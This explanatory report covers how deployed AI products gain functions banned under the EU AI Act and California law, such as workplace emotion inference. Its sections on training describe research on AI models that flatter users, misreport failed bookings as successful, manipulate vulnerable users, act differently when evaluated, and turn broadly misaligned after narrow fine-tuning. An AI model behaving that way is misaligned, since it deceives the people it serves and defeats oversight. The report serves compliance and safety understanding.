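# Detecting Prohibited Functions That Deployed AI Systems Acquire Without Approval

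## What capability creep is and which functions are prohibited

Capability creep occurs when an AI system already in use gradually gains functions that nobody reviewed or approved. An organisation buys a product for one job and checks it for that job. Months later, the product may also do something else because the supplier switched on a feature or replaced the underlying model, or because an employee connected it to another program. Most of these added functions are harmless and some are useful, but the law forbids a few functions outright in certain settings, and an organisation can end up running one without anyone there having decided to. Finding such a function requires comparing what the system does now with both what was approved and what the law allows where the system runs.

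Capability creep is related to an older idea, "function creep", which writers on surveillance and data protection use for the spread of a system beyond its original purpose. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". For Koops, creep differs from ordinary innovation because people mistake a change in kind for a small step, and so never have the debate it should have prompted. But people can disagree about what a system's "proper activity" is. Someone who has to search a product for unapproved functions needs a more definite standard, and a written list of approved functions provides one.

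### Ability, function and use

In a hypothetical example, an employer with 2,000 staff runs a meeting assistant on 10,000 recorded meetings a month. The employer approved the assistant only to transcribe and summarise the meetings.

The model inside the assistant can do far more than that. With the right prompt, it could translate the transcript, draft a contract, or guess from the recording that one of the speakers was annoyed. Each of these is an ability, meaning something a model can do if someone prompts or connects it in the right way, even if the product never does it.

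A function is something the product does in operation, with an output that a person or another program can use. If the meeting records one day contain a new field, "engagement: 62", the assistant has a new function, even if no one has opened the field yet. A use is what people do with the output. For example, a manager might look at the engagement figures before deciding on bonuses. A use can also go wrong without a new function. The same manager might paste the approved transcripts into a separate chatbot and ask who on the team is about to resign, and the assistant would still be the product the employer approved.

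Confusing these makes a search unreliable. An auditor who gets the model to name a speaker's mood has shown that the model has that ability, but general-purpose models have so many abilities that one more proves little about the product. An auditor who inspects only the product will not find the manager using the chatbot.

An unapproved function is one that is not on the approved list. It may well be lawful, as with live translation into Polish. A prohibited function is one that a law, or a policy that binds the organisation, forbids in the setting where the system runs. The setting matters because the same voice analysis can be lawful on a customer hotline and unlawful in a staff meeting.

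### How often a search goes wrong

A detection method's miss rate is the share of real cases it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither rate means much without the base rate, which is how common real cases are among everything the method examines.

Suppose the assistant attaches a mood score to 20 of the month's 10,000 meetings, a base rate of 0.2%, because one team switched on a trial feature. Suppose also that the employer scans all the records with a tool that misses 10% of real scores and falsely flags 2% of harmless records. (These numbers are assumptions too.) The tool flags 18 of the 20 real cases and about 200 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is genuine. If half of all meetings had a mood score instead, the same tool would flag 4,500 real cases and 100 harmless ones, and 98% of its flags would be genuine.

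An overall accuracy figure hides all this, because if only 20 of 10,000 records are real cases, a tool that never flagged anything would still classify 99.8% of the records correctly.

The two missed records also hardly matter if the employer only wants to know whether the function exists, since any one of the other 18 is enough to show that it does, but they matter if the employer wants to work out whose meetings the product scored.

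### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has banned a list of practices since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of analyses by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

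The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the fullest account of what the bans mean. According to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the Commission published the text on 4 February 2025 and formally enacted it in July. The interpretations and examples below come from the February version. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce the bans, so they are a good guide to how an inspector will interpret the bans.

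Five of the bans matter most for a product that drifts:

| Point of Article 5(1) | What it bans | Invented example in the meeting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or probably will | Invents a deadline to push an employee into signing away a large claim |
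| (b) Exploitation of vulnerabilities | Exploiting age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same distortion and harm | Aims that pressure at staff whose remarks suggest they are in debt |
| (d) Crime prediction | Predicting a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Flags a speaker as a likely thief from personality traits |
| (f) Emotion inference | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Scores each speaker's mood from the voice |
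| (g) Biometric categorisation | Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Guesses a speaker's race from the sound of the voice |

The other bans in the original list concern social scoring, the untargeted scraping of face images, and live biometric identification by police.

To apply the manipulation ban in point (a), an authority must establish that the system deploys one of the listed techniques. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, whether by design or only in effect, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission also wants a plausible causal link between these elements.

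A system can pick up manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, either from its training data or from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the answers people rate highly and that a model can game. A product can therefore fall under this ban without any change to its list of features. The European Commission would not apply the ban where the manipulation is merely incidental and the supplier took suitable preventive measures. Its examples of deceptive techniques include a system that detects when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it once the evaluation ends, which tests alone could miss.

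The harm condition, which also applies to point (b), means that the prohibition doesn't cover much behavior that is merely pushy. An assistant that repeatedly prompts staff to turn on recording may break the employer's policy, but it seems unlikely to cause significant harm.

The crime-prediction ban applies to predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The European Commission also excludes predictions about places, companies and administrative offences, and it addresses separately how far the ban applies to private businesses. An employer is therefore a less obvious target than a police force, but a "fraud risk" flag that the assistant based only on a personality profile would still merit legal review.

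Point (g) covers only certain traits. Age and sex are not among them, so a feature that estimates a speaker's age from the voice falls outside this ban. The ban also applies only to inferences from biometric data. If the assistant concluded from what someone said in a meeting that she belongs to a union, it would have used her words and not her voice. Point (g) would not cover that inference, but data protection law restricts the handling of data about union membership.

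### Where the emotion ban begins and ends

Point (f) is the ban that a meeting assistant is most likely to violate. The European Commission gives a similar example, software that infers emotions from voices and images in hybrid video calls to help a team manage its emotional dynamics and prevent conflict. The ban applies even though the software is meant to help. The Commission generally wants Article 5 read narrowly, partly because the fines are so high, but it reads the terms of point (f) broadly. "Emotions" range from anger to amusement, and relabelling anger as an "angry attitude" does not avoid the ban. "Workplace" includes any physical or virtual place of work, and the protection extends to contractors, trainees, volunteers and job candidates.

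The European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data that technical processing extracts from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban covers a score based on voice, face, posture or typing rhythm, but not one based on written text. Two versions of the meeting assistant could therefore write "frustrated" into the same field, one working from the transcript and the other from the audio, and only the audio version would breach the ban. Because the output would be the same, someone has to check which input the system used. A transcript is also a less clear case than the Commission's own example, the tone of a written article, because the text began as speech. A model that takes in audio and produces the summary in a single step may draw on both the words and the voice.

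The definition of biometric data is in dispute. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, biometric data must allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition lacks that requirement, and the Commission relies on this broader wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of this ban, objects that recital 14 of the Act calls for reading the term in light of the GDPR. If a court agreed, the ban would no longer cover systems that infer mood from a voice but cannot identify the speaker. It would probably cover an assistant that recognises speakers by voice in order to label them under either reading.

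**Distinguishing emotions from expressions and physical states.** The note "raised voice" in a transcript describes a readily apparent expression, which recital 18 excludes from the definition, whereas "angry" is an inference about an emotion. The recital also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers as an example. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, physical states are hard to tell from emotions, because pain and fatigue show in expressions that an observer can mistake for emotions, and neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether "mood" counts as an emotion. A "fatigue" label is therefore weak evidence of what the model has detected.

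**Medical and safety reasons.** These exceptions are narrower than they sound. By the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the guidelines:

- a therapeutic use needs a medical device with the EU's CE conformity mark
- "safety" means protecting life and health, and does not stretch to protecting property or preventing fraud
- general well-being monitoring, such as detecting stress or burnout, does not qualify
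- the employer may not reuse the data for anything else.

An employer that defended its mood scores as concern for overworked staff would probably lose.

A call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in customers, but not to track it in its own agents. When the meeting assistant records a sales call, both people are on the same audio, so a feature meant for the customer can easily score the employee as well. The European Commission addresses this only briefly, in an example about supermarkets and banks that watch for suspicious customers. It says the business must make sure that it tracks no employees and must have sufficient safeguards.

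Under the only exception for staff, a call centre may use emotion recognition purely for an employee's own training, provided the people responsible for HR never receive the results and the results don't affect the working relationship. Lawful and unlawful systems could therefore run identical software and differ only in their access rights.

The Act classes emotion recognition that falls outside the ban as high-risk. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

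**Emotion inference as a side function.** This boundary of the ban matters most for capability creep and is the least settled. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban reaches systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription system that can also infer emotions. The doubt arises because point (f) covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", and the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that has the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions. A supplier could therefore argue that it sold only a transcription tool.

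However, the European Commission suggests in a footnote that, for a system on sale, the ability to infer emotions may be enough for the prohibition to apply. Taken literally, this would prohibit many general-purpose models for that ability alone. It is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the same text, where the Commission accepts that a general-purpose system may have this ability as long as nobody uses it at work or in education without a medical or safety reason.

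The argument helps the employer less. The words "for this specific purpose" do not qualify "use", which the ban covers separately. An employer that runs a mood score on staff meetings is using a system that infers employees' emotions, whatever it bought the system for. Until a court rules, an auditor who finds such a score should probably treat it as a likely breach by the employer and an open question for the supplier.

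It is similarly unclear whether point (f) covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as covering only emotions, while the Commission and the Dutch data protection authority include intentions. A feature that predicted from faces on video calls that someone was about to resign would be covered only under the broader reading.

### Profiling is mostly regulated, not banned

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict their performance at work, economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. This definition is wide enough to cover the meeting assistant if it began to calculate how often each employee interrupts colleagues, or to rate people's reliability by the action items they failed to complete.

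That would not make the function prohibited. Profiling needs a legal basis, and the organisation must tell people about the processing of their data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with some exceptions. An employer that discovers a reliability score therefore has to find out why the score exists, on what legal basis, and who acts on it before it can judge whether the score is lawful.

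Profiling breaches the AI Act only when it meets the conditions of one of the bans. Crime prediction is the clearest case, since point (d) uses the GDPR's notion of profiling. The ban on social scoring can also apply if a score for someone's behaviour or personality leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour.

The European Commission stresses that a practice the AI Act permits can still be unlawful under other EU law. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority used the GDPR against Budapest Bank's emotion analysis of recorded calls.

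### Who answers for a function that nobody approved

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies a system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. For the meeting assistant, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer. A team leader who works within the employer's procedures and under its control does not become a deployer, so the employer remains responsible for what the team leader does with the assistant.

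The contract gives employers little protection. The European Commission reads "use" to include any misuse that may amount to a prohibited practice, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. In its example, an employer uses a system to infer emotions at work even though the terms of use exclude this, and the ban still applies to the employer.

The European Commission expects an AI system to comply in every phase of its life, even after it has been approved at purchase. This includes ongoing monitoring and updates so that the system does not come to result in a prohibited practice. The Commission divides this work according to who is best placed to do it, which depends on who controls the system's design and who controls its actual use.

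Providers of general-purpose systems should not supply a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, or that customers are reasonably likely to use directly for a prohibited purpose. The European Commission expects providers to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. Providers should also exclude prohibited uses in their terms and explain what human oversight the system needs. Deployers must not bypass the safeguards.

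How much protection this gives depends on the ban. A chatbot's provider can design against manipulation and test for it, because manipulation happens in the product's own behaviour. But whether emotion inference is lawful depends on where the customer runs the system, which the provider may have no way of knowing. The European Commission accepts that for bans of this kind a provider may have to rely mainly on instructions and restrictions of use. Providers may in some cases monitor for misuse, but not to the point of monitoring their customers' activities in general. They must act once they learn of a specific misuse, for instance through a report or checks on a platform they run themselves. Most of the search falls to the employer, because it knows the setting and its supplier may take a long time to notice a mood score in staff meetings.

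### Bans that arrive after the product

When a change in the law takes effect, it can immediately make an unchanged product unlawful. The discussion so far has assumed that only the product changes.

The list in Article 5 has already grown. A ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual and intimate content and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Digital Omnibus that introduced the ban also postponed the high-risk duties. An image generator could have acquired a prohibited function that day without any change to its code or weights. If the meeting assistant came with a tool for illustrating slides, the employer would now have to check that tool against a rule that may not have existed when the employer approved the product.

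California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883, on workplace surveillance tools, on 30 September 2026. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists it among that day's signatures, and CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) lists it as Chapter 853 of the Statutes of 2026. The enacted text has no urgency clause and sets no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under the usual rule for California bills, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) explains.

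The law's core provision prohibits employers from using a workplace surveillance tool that uses AI on employees to recognise, infer or predict someone's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). The law defines a surveillance tool as any system that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. Read literally, this includes software that records and transcribes meetings.

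The enacted text of the California law does not limit the ban to biometric data, although the Associated Press story on the signing, ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), describes it as a ban on predicting emotional states from such data. On the Commission's reading, the EU ban does not cover a sentiment score that the meeting assistant computes from written transcripts. From January, the same score would probably be unlawful for any of the 2,000 staff who work in California.

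The law still lets employers use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", but it does not define safety. It also exempts certain aircraft, defence, space and national security work governed by federal rules or contracts. It has no medical exception.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, and the text does not specify how to count them. If all 2,000 employees worked in California and each scored employee counted as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million. If each scored meeting counted as one instead, the maximum would be $5 million a month.

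A list of prohibited functions should be based on the enacted text. According to CalMatters, earlier versions of the bill would also have restricted facial recognition and inferences about veteran status, ancestral history, religious beliefs and disability. Those restrictions were removed before the bill was signed, but on 2 October 2026 the summary at the top of GovBuddy's page, marked as checked that day, still described one of the broader versions.

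Functions of this kind are already in use. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health provider Kaiser Permanente and has struggled, because of her hoarse voice, with software that scores her empathy. California's Labor Commissioner or a court will have to decide whether an empathy score amounts to an inference about an "emotional state". The employer could say that the score measures job performance, but Pillion's difficulty suggests that the software relies at least partly on how her voice sounds.

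## How prohibited functions enter a product

A deployed product can gain a prohibited function in three ways. Someone can add a module, meaning a separate piece of software with its own output. Someone can retrain or replace the model, which changes how an existing feature behaves. Or someone can give an unchanged model a new instruction, a memory or a new kind of input that lets it use an ability it already had. Each route leaves different traces, which different people can see.

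### Added modules

Modules are the easiest additions to trace because suppliers normally announce them. The conferencing service Callbridge announced one in the release note *Improved meeting summaries with sentiment analysis and Insight bar*. Its summaries of transcribed meetings gained an overall tone score, a tally of positive and negative sentences, and a bar that takes the host to the relevant points in the recording. An employer that had approved only transcripts and summaries would have found a tone score inside the summary. The score seems to come from the words alone, so it is more of a problem under the new California law than under the EU's emotion ban.

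Vendors often mention the relevant feature only in passing. Zoom listed "speech analytics and live sentiment" at the end of a sentence about its contact-centre assistant, after chat summaries and follow-up tasks. A company can also get a function with a licence it bought for something else. Webex's "Advanced Sentiment" feature, which scores customers and agents separately, is available with several licences, including one called "Analytics + Transcription". A company that bought this licence for the transcripts would also have access to agent scoring. Agent scores are the first to check because the EU ban protects employees, not callers.

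A feature's name is a poor guide to what it does. *Wordly adds live audience reactions to meeting captions* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the caption and translation service Wordly added "sentiment tracking" to its meetings platform on 10 November 2026. Attendees use their phones to react to moments in the captions, and organisers see the reactions as they come in. Because attendees report their own reactions, the software does not have to guess them from faces or voices. Searching release notes for "sentiment" would flag this harmless feature and could miss a voice-based score called "engagement".

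The supplier's product team knows about a new module months before its customers do. The employer's administrator can notice it on the day of release, from the release note or a new switch in the settings, and so can any user who sees the new field. Detection is harder when the employer's staff connect another company's service, such as a coaching app that reads the meeting recordings. The assistant's supplier may then see only that another program has access. The person who made the connection knows about it, and so does anyone at the employer who reviews such permissions.

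### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank added emotion analysis to its customer calls, and the case shows how long such a function can run without the people it affects finding out. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published the Hungarian authority's summary in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and designated employees used the list to choose which customers the bank should call back. The software kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

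The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) that the software measured silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech. The authority examined the period from May 2018 to September 2021. It also found that the bank had analysed its employees' voices to measure their performance, without a system of protections for them.

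In its own impact assessment, the bank confirmed that the processing used AI and posed a high risk to people's fundamental rights, but claimed that it made no automated decisions. The authority disagreed, because the ranking influenced employees' choice of whom to call. The bank admitted that it had not told customers that AI would analyse their calls because, it said, this would have made the introductions too long. Customers also had no technical means of objecting. According to the EDPB summary, the bank planned and ran the processing in full knowledge of this, and had not put the safeguards in its documents into practice.

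On 8 February 2022 the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotional states unless it could bring the processing into line with the GDPR. The bank also had to limit its use of employees' data to what was necessary and inform them properly. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints (€650,000 to €700,000, depending on the account), which was Hungary's highest data protection fine at the time, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022). The authority also found that the software was poor at predicting emotions, which counted against the bank because an unreliable tool could hardly justify the intrusion.

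The bank ran the analysis knowingly, so this is not strictly capability creep, but the case still helps show who can notice an added module. Callers had no way to notice it, but the employees who worked from the ranked list had the evidence, and whoever wrote the impact assessment could have checked its claims against that list. The authority learned of the practice only by chance, during another procedure.

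### How training on approval rewards flattery

A retrained model usually adds no field or menu item, so a list of features will look the same before and after. Suppliers change models mainly by replacing them with newer versions or by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new data so that their weights and behaviour change.

Many suppliers train partly on human approval, and this can produce sycophancy: agreement or flattery where the user needed a correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism mathematically. Training starts from a base model that gives each possible answer some probability. A second model, trained on people's choices between answers, assigns each answer a reward. In the idealised case, training then changes the probabilities as follows:

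new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the training, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a user states a false belief, which the base model endorses in 30% of its answers and corrects in the other 70%. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so each agreeing answer earns a reward of 1 and each correction earns 0. Agreement rises from 30% to 54% at strength β = 1, and to 76% at β = 2. If the base model had agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to just 2.7% at β = 1, so the same reward produces little agreement in a model that almost always corrects the belief.

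Shapira and colleagues proved that training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than corrections, where β is the strength of training. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections have higher rewards on average. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

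### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It began rolling out an update to the GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI later reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

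The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The company put the positive results ahead of the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

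The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its metrics included thumbs-up ratings. Training had just rewarded the model for earning those ratings, so a model that had learned to earn them would tend to pass the test.

By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. It also admitted that its release notes contained too little about the changes. Customers who relied on those notes would have missed the change, but they might have caught it over the weekend by asking the model the same questions every day.

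### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced a more severe version of the failure in simulation. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and give it positive or negative ratings. They trained the model on these ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle. The four settings were therapy-style conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

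Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to report failed bookings as successful because simulated users gave bad ratings to error messages. In the therapy setting, it encouraged drug use and violence in people who wanted that encouragement.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward such answers. The model learned to identify these users from cues in their background descriptions and to encourage their harmful wishes, while it treated nearly everyone else properly. At an employer with 2,000 staff, 2% would be 40 people. A reviewer who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen employees would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing all 40.

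Adding safety examples did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard sycophancy and toxicity tests showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

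The study used simulated users and fairly small models, and Williams and colleagues call parts of the set-up unrealistic. It shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

People favour agreeable answers much more in some settings than in others. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers, measuring how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and only 1.5 percentage points, and much of the preference came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote for the answer they like. It was slightly negative in a collection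 that sampled annotators across five countries to capture diverse values. A supplier that trains on its users' votes therefore has more reason to worry than the averages suggest.

Flattery can also enter through the written rubric that a language model follows when it grades answers during training, a method suppliers increasingly use. In one experiment with a small model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics emphasising values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played those values down. The effect is modest, and the supplier could anticipate it by reading the rubric critically.

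*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated two behaviours that earlier studies had often treated as one. The study tested 13 versions of open models, from the base model to the released assistant. Base models already shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, but they largely kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with later training gave way to that objection more often than its base model did. An update to this later training can therefore make an assistant more likely to give way when a user objects, without changing how it handles a plain question.

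### Broad changes after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and published it in Nature in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and then asked it about unrelated subjects. Some of its answers recommended violence as a quick way to make money, and others advocated eradicating humanity. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

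The rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they presented the same code as material for a security course. Most of the effect disappeared, so the insecure code alone was evidently not the cause.

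*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that a model has an internal representation of the kind of person who would write a given text, and that training on competently bad data shifts this representation in every context at once. In the paper's experiments, blocking a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

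Schreiber and Goldstein later reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three others showed it in one of their two runs. On average, the misalignment appeared after the models had learned 93% of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment entirely and kept at least 90% of the coding skill.

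In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They scored each change as a share of the largest possible increase in that behaviour. A model that deceived in 50% of test answers before fine-tuning and 65% afterwards would score 0.15 ÷ 0.50, or 0.3. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. Schreiber and Goldstein had earlier found larger models more susceptible. The two results may be compatible, since the largest model in the later study had 70 billion parameters and most of that study's datasets had nothing to do with insecure code.

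Deception changed more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 datasets. The usual test, a single score on Betley's eight questions, often missed such changes. On average, models fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.00 on that test, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the more detailed measure.

Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no shift. This offers buyers some reassurance, because the danger lies mainly in bad training data, and an increase in deceptive answers would not by itself meet the conditions of the EU's manipulation ban. Only the supplier can notice a shift in time, because it holds the data and can test intermediate versions. An employer receives only the finished model and may not learn that the supplier has fine-tuned it.

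### Abilities that arrive with a general model

Some prohibited functions need no new module or retraining. A language model learns to predict what comes next in text that people wrote, and what people write depends on their mood, education and loyalties, so a model that infers these from the text predicts better. For example, an apology is more likely than a joke to follow "I have now asked for this three times". A model trained on recordings receives pitch, pace and hesitation as well as words, and an irritated speaker tends to continue differently from a calm one. A model can therefore learn to guess moods and traits without anyone labelling emotions or building a feature to detect them, though its guesses may not be accurate.

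Yao and colleagues found a simple case of this. Every base model they tested gave more weight to a claim from a professor who specialised in the topic than to one from an unreliable source. Nobody had built a credibility score into these models, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

**Prompts.** One sentence in a system prompt can turn an ability into a function. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday situations. They recorded which of two options a model recommended by default, then added a sentence to the system prompt telling it to get the customer to take the other one. In one example, an airline customer with very little money asks whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund every time without the added sentence, but with it, the model recommended the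 voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's choice. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that did so rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. The researchers also paired each customer who disclosed a problem with one who said the opposite. The added sentence raised the share of replies that used the disclosure as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who said money was no issue. The difference was 6.7 points for anxious customers. Customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject were not exploited more than knowledgeable ones.

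GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the operator's choice in at most 2.1% of replies. A prompt that is nearly harmless with one model can therefore be manipulative with another, so a supplier that swaps models may activate a function that someone wrote into the prompt long before.

**Memory.** An assistant can store notes about users and carry them from one conversation to the next. A product that uses those notes to assess people is profiling them. Memory can also change how the assistant responds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation also increased such agreement, even when the conversation came from a different user, while long neutral text slightly reduced it.

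**New inputs.** *Microsoft Teams has a slightly creepy new feature* (Moore, July 2026) reported that an AI tool in Microsoft's meeting software would watch and listen to meetings if customers allowed it. Its stated purpose is to help with gaps in people's knowledge, not to read their moods. But the EU's ban on emotion recognition depends on whether a system works from the voice or only from the words, so adding this kind of input can change a product's legal position even if its outputs keep the same names.

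Organisations can foresee how prohibited functions might enter a product. The Danish finance ministry's agency Økonomistyrelsen and the state's IT provider Statens It, which serves about 42,000 users, assessed Microsoft's Copilot assistant in *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026). They listed as separate risks that staff would gradually start using Copilot beyond its intended purposes, that someone would use it to profile people, and that Microsoft would change its functions to people's detriment. They approved three types of use and excluded profiling from the assessment. But this exclusion did not remove Copilot's ability to profile people, and it can still respond to an employee who asks it to compare colleagues.

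When a prohibited function enters through a prompt, memory or a new input, the first person able to notice is whoever writes the prompt, turns on the memory or enables the input. That person may see the change as only a small convenience. The supplier may have nothing to announce, and the model's version number can stay the same.

### Three new functions in the meeting assistant

The events and figures that follow, for the hypothetical employer's meeting assistant, are invented.

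In March, the supplier releases a trial feature that computes an "engagement" score from the sound of each speaker's voice. One team leader switches it on, and it scores 20 of that month's 10,000 meetings. The supplier has known about the feature since design began, the administrator could read about it on the day of release, and the team sees the scores after its first meeting. If "engagement" counts as an emotion, the employer is probably in breach from that first meeting on.

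In June, the supplier retrains the summarising model on thumbs-up ratings. Team leaders give most of the ratings, and they like summaries in which everyone has agreed to something. The assistant starts to record agreement where a participant merely fell silent, and it falsely adds that colleagues have already accepted their tasks. If this happens in 3% of summaries, it affects 300 a month. A participant who reads carefully can spot a false statement in one summary, but may take it for an ordinary mistake. Only someone who compares summaries from before and after the update is likely to see the pattern, and the supplier could have made that comparison before release. The EU's manipulation ban would become relevant if, for example, an employee gave up a large claim because the summary convinced her that she had already agreed to give it up.

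In September, an HR adviser edits the summary template to include a line on each participant's attitude to a planned reorganisation. The adviser also turns on the memory so that the assistant can refer to earlier meetings. With five employees in an average meeting, the assistant writes 50,000 such lines a month, about 25 for each of the 2,000 staff. By October it holds a profile of nearly every employee. The supplier has changed nothing, and apart from the adviser, only people who can open the template, the summaries or the memory store could find out what the assistant is doing. The assistant still works from transcripts, but if the employer later lets it process the audio directly, the emotion ban could apply to the same line in the template.

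## Listing what the system contains and what it is approved to do

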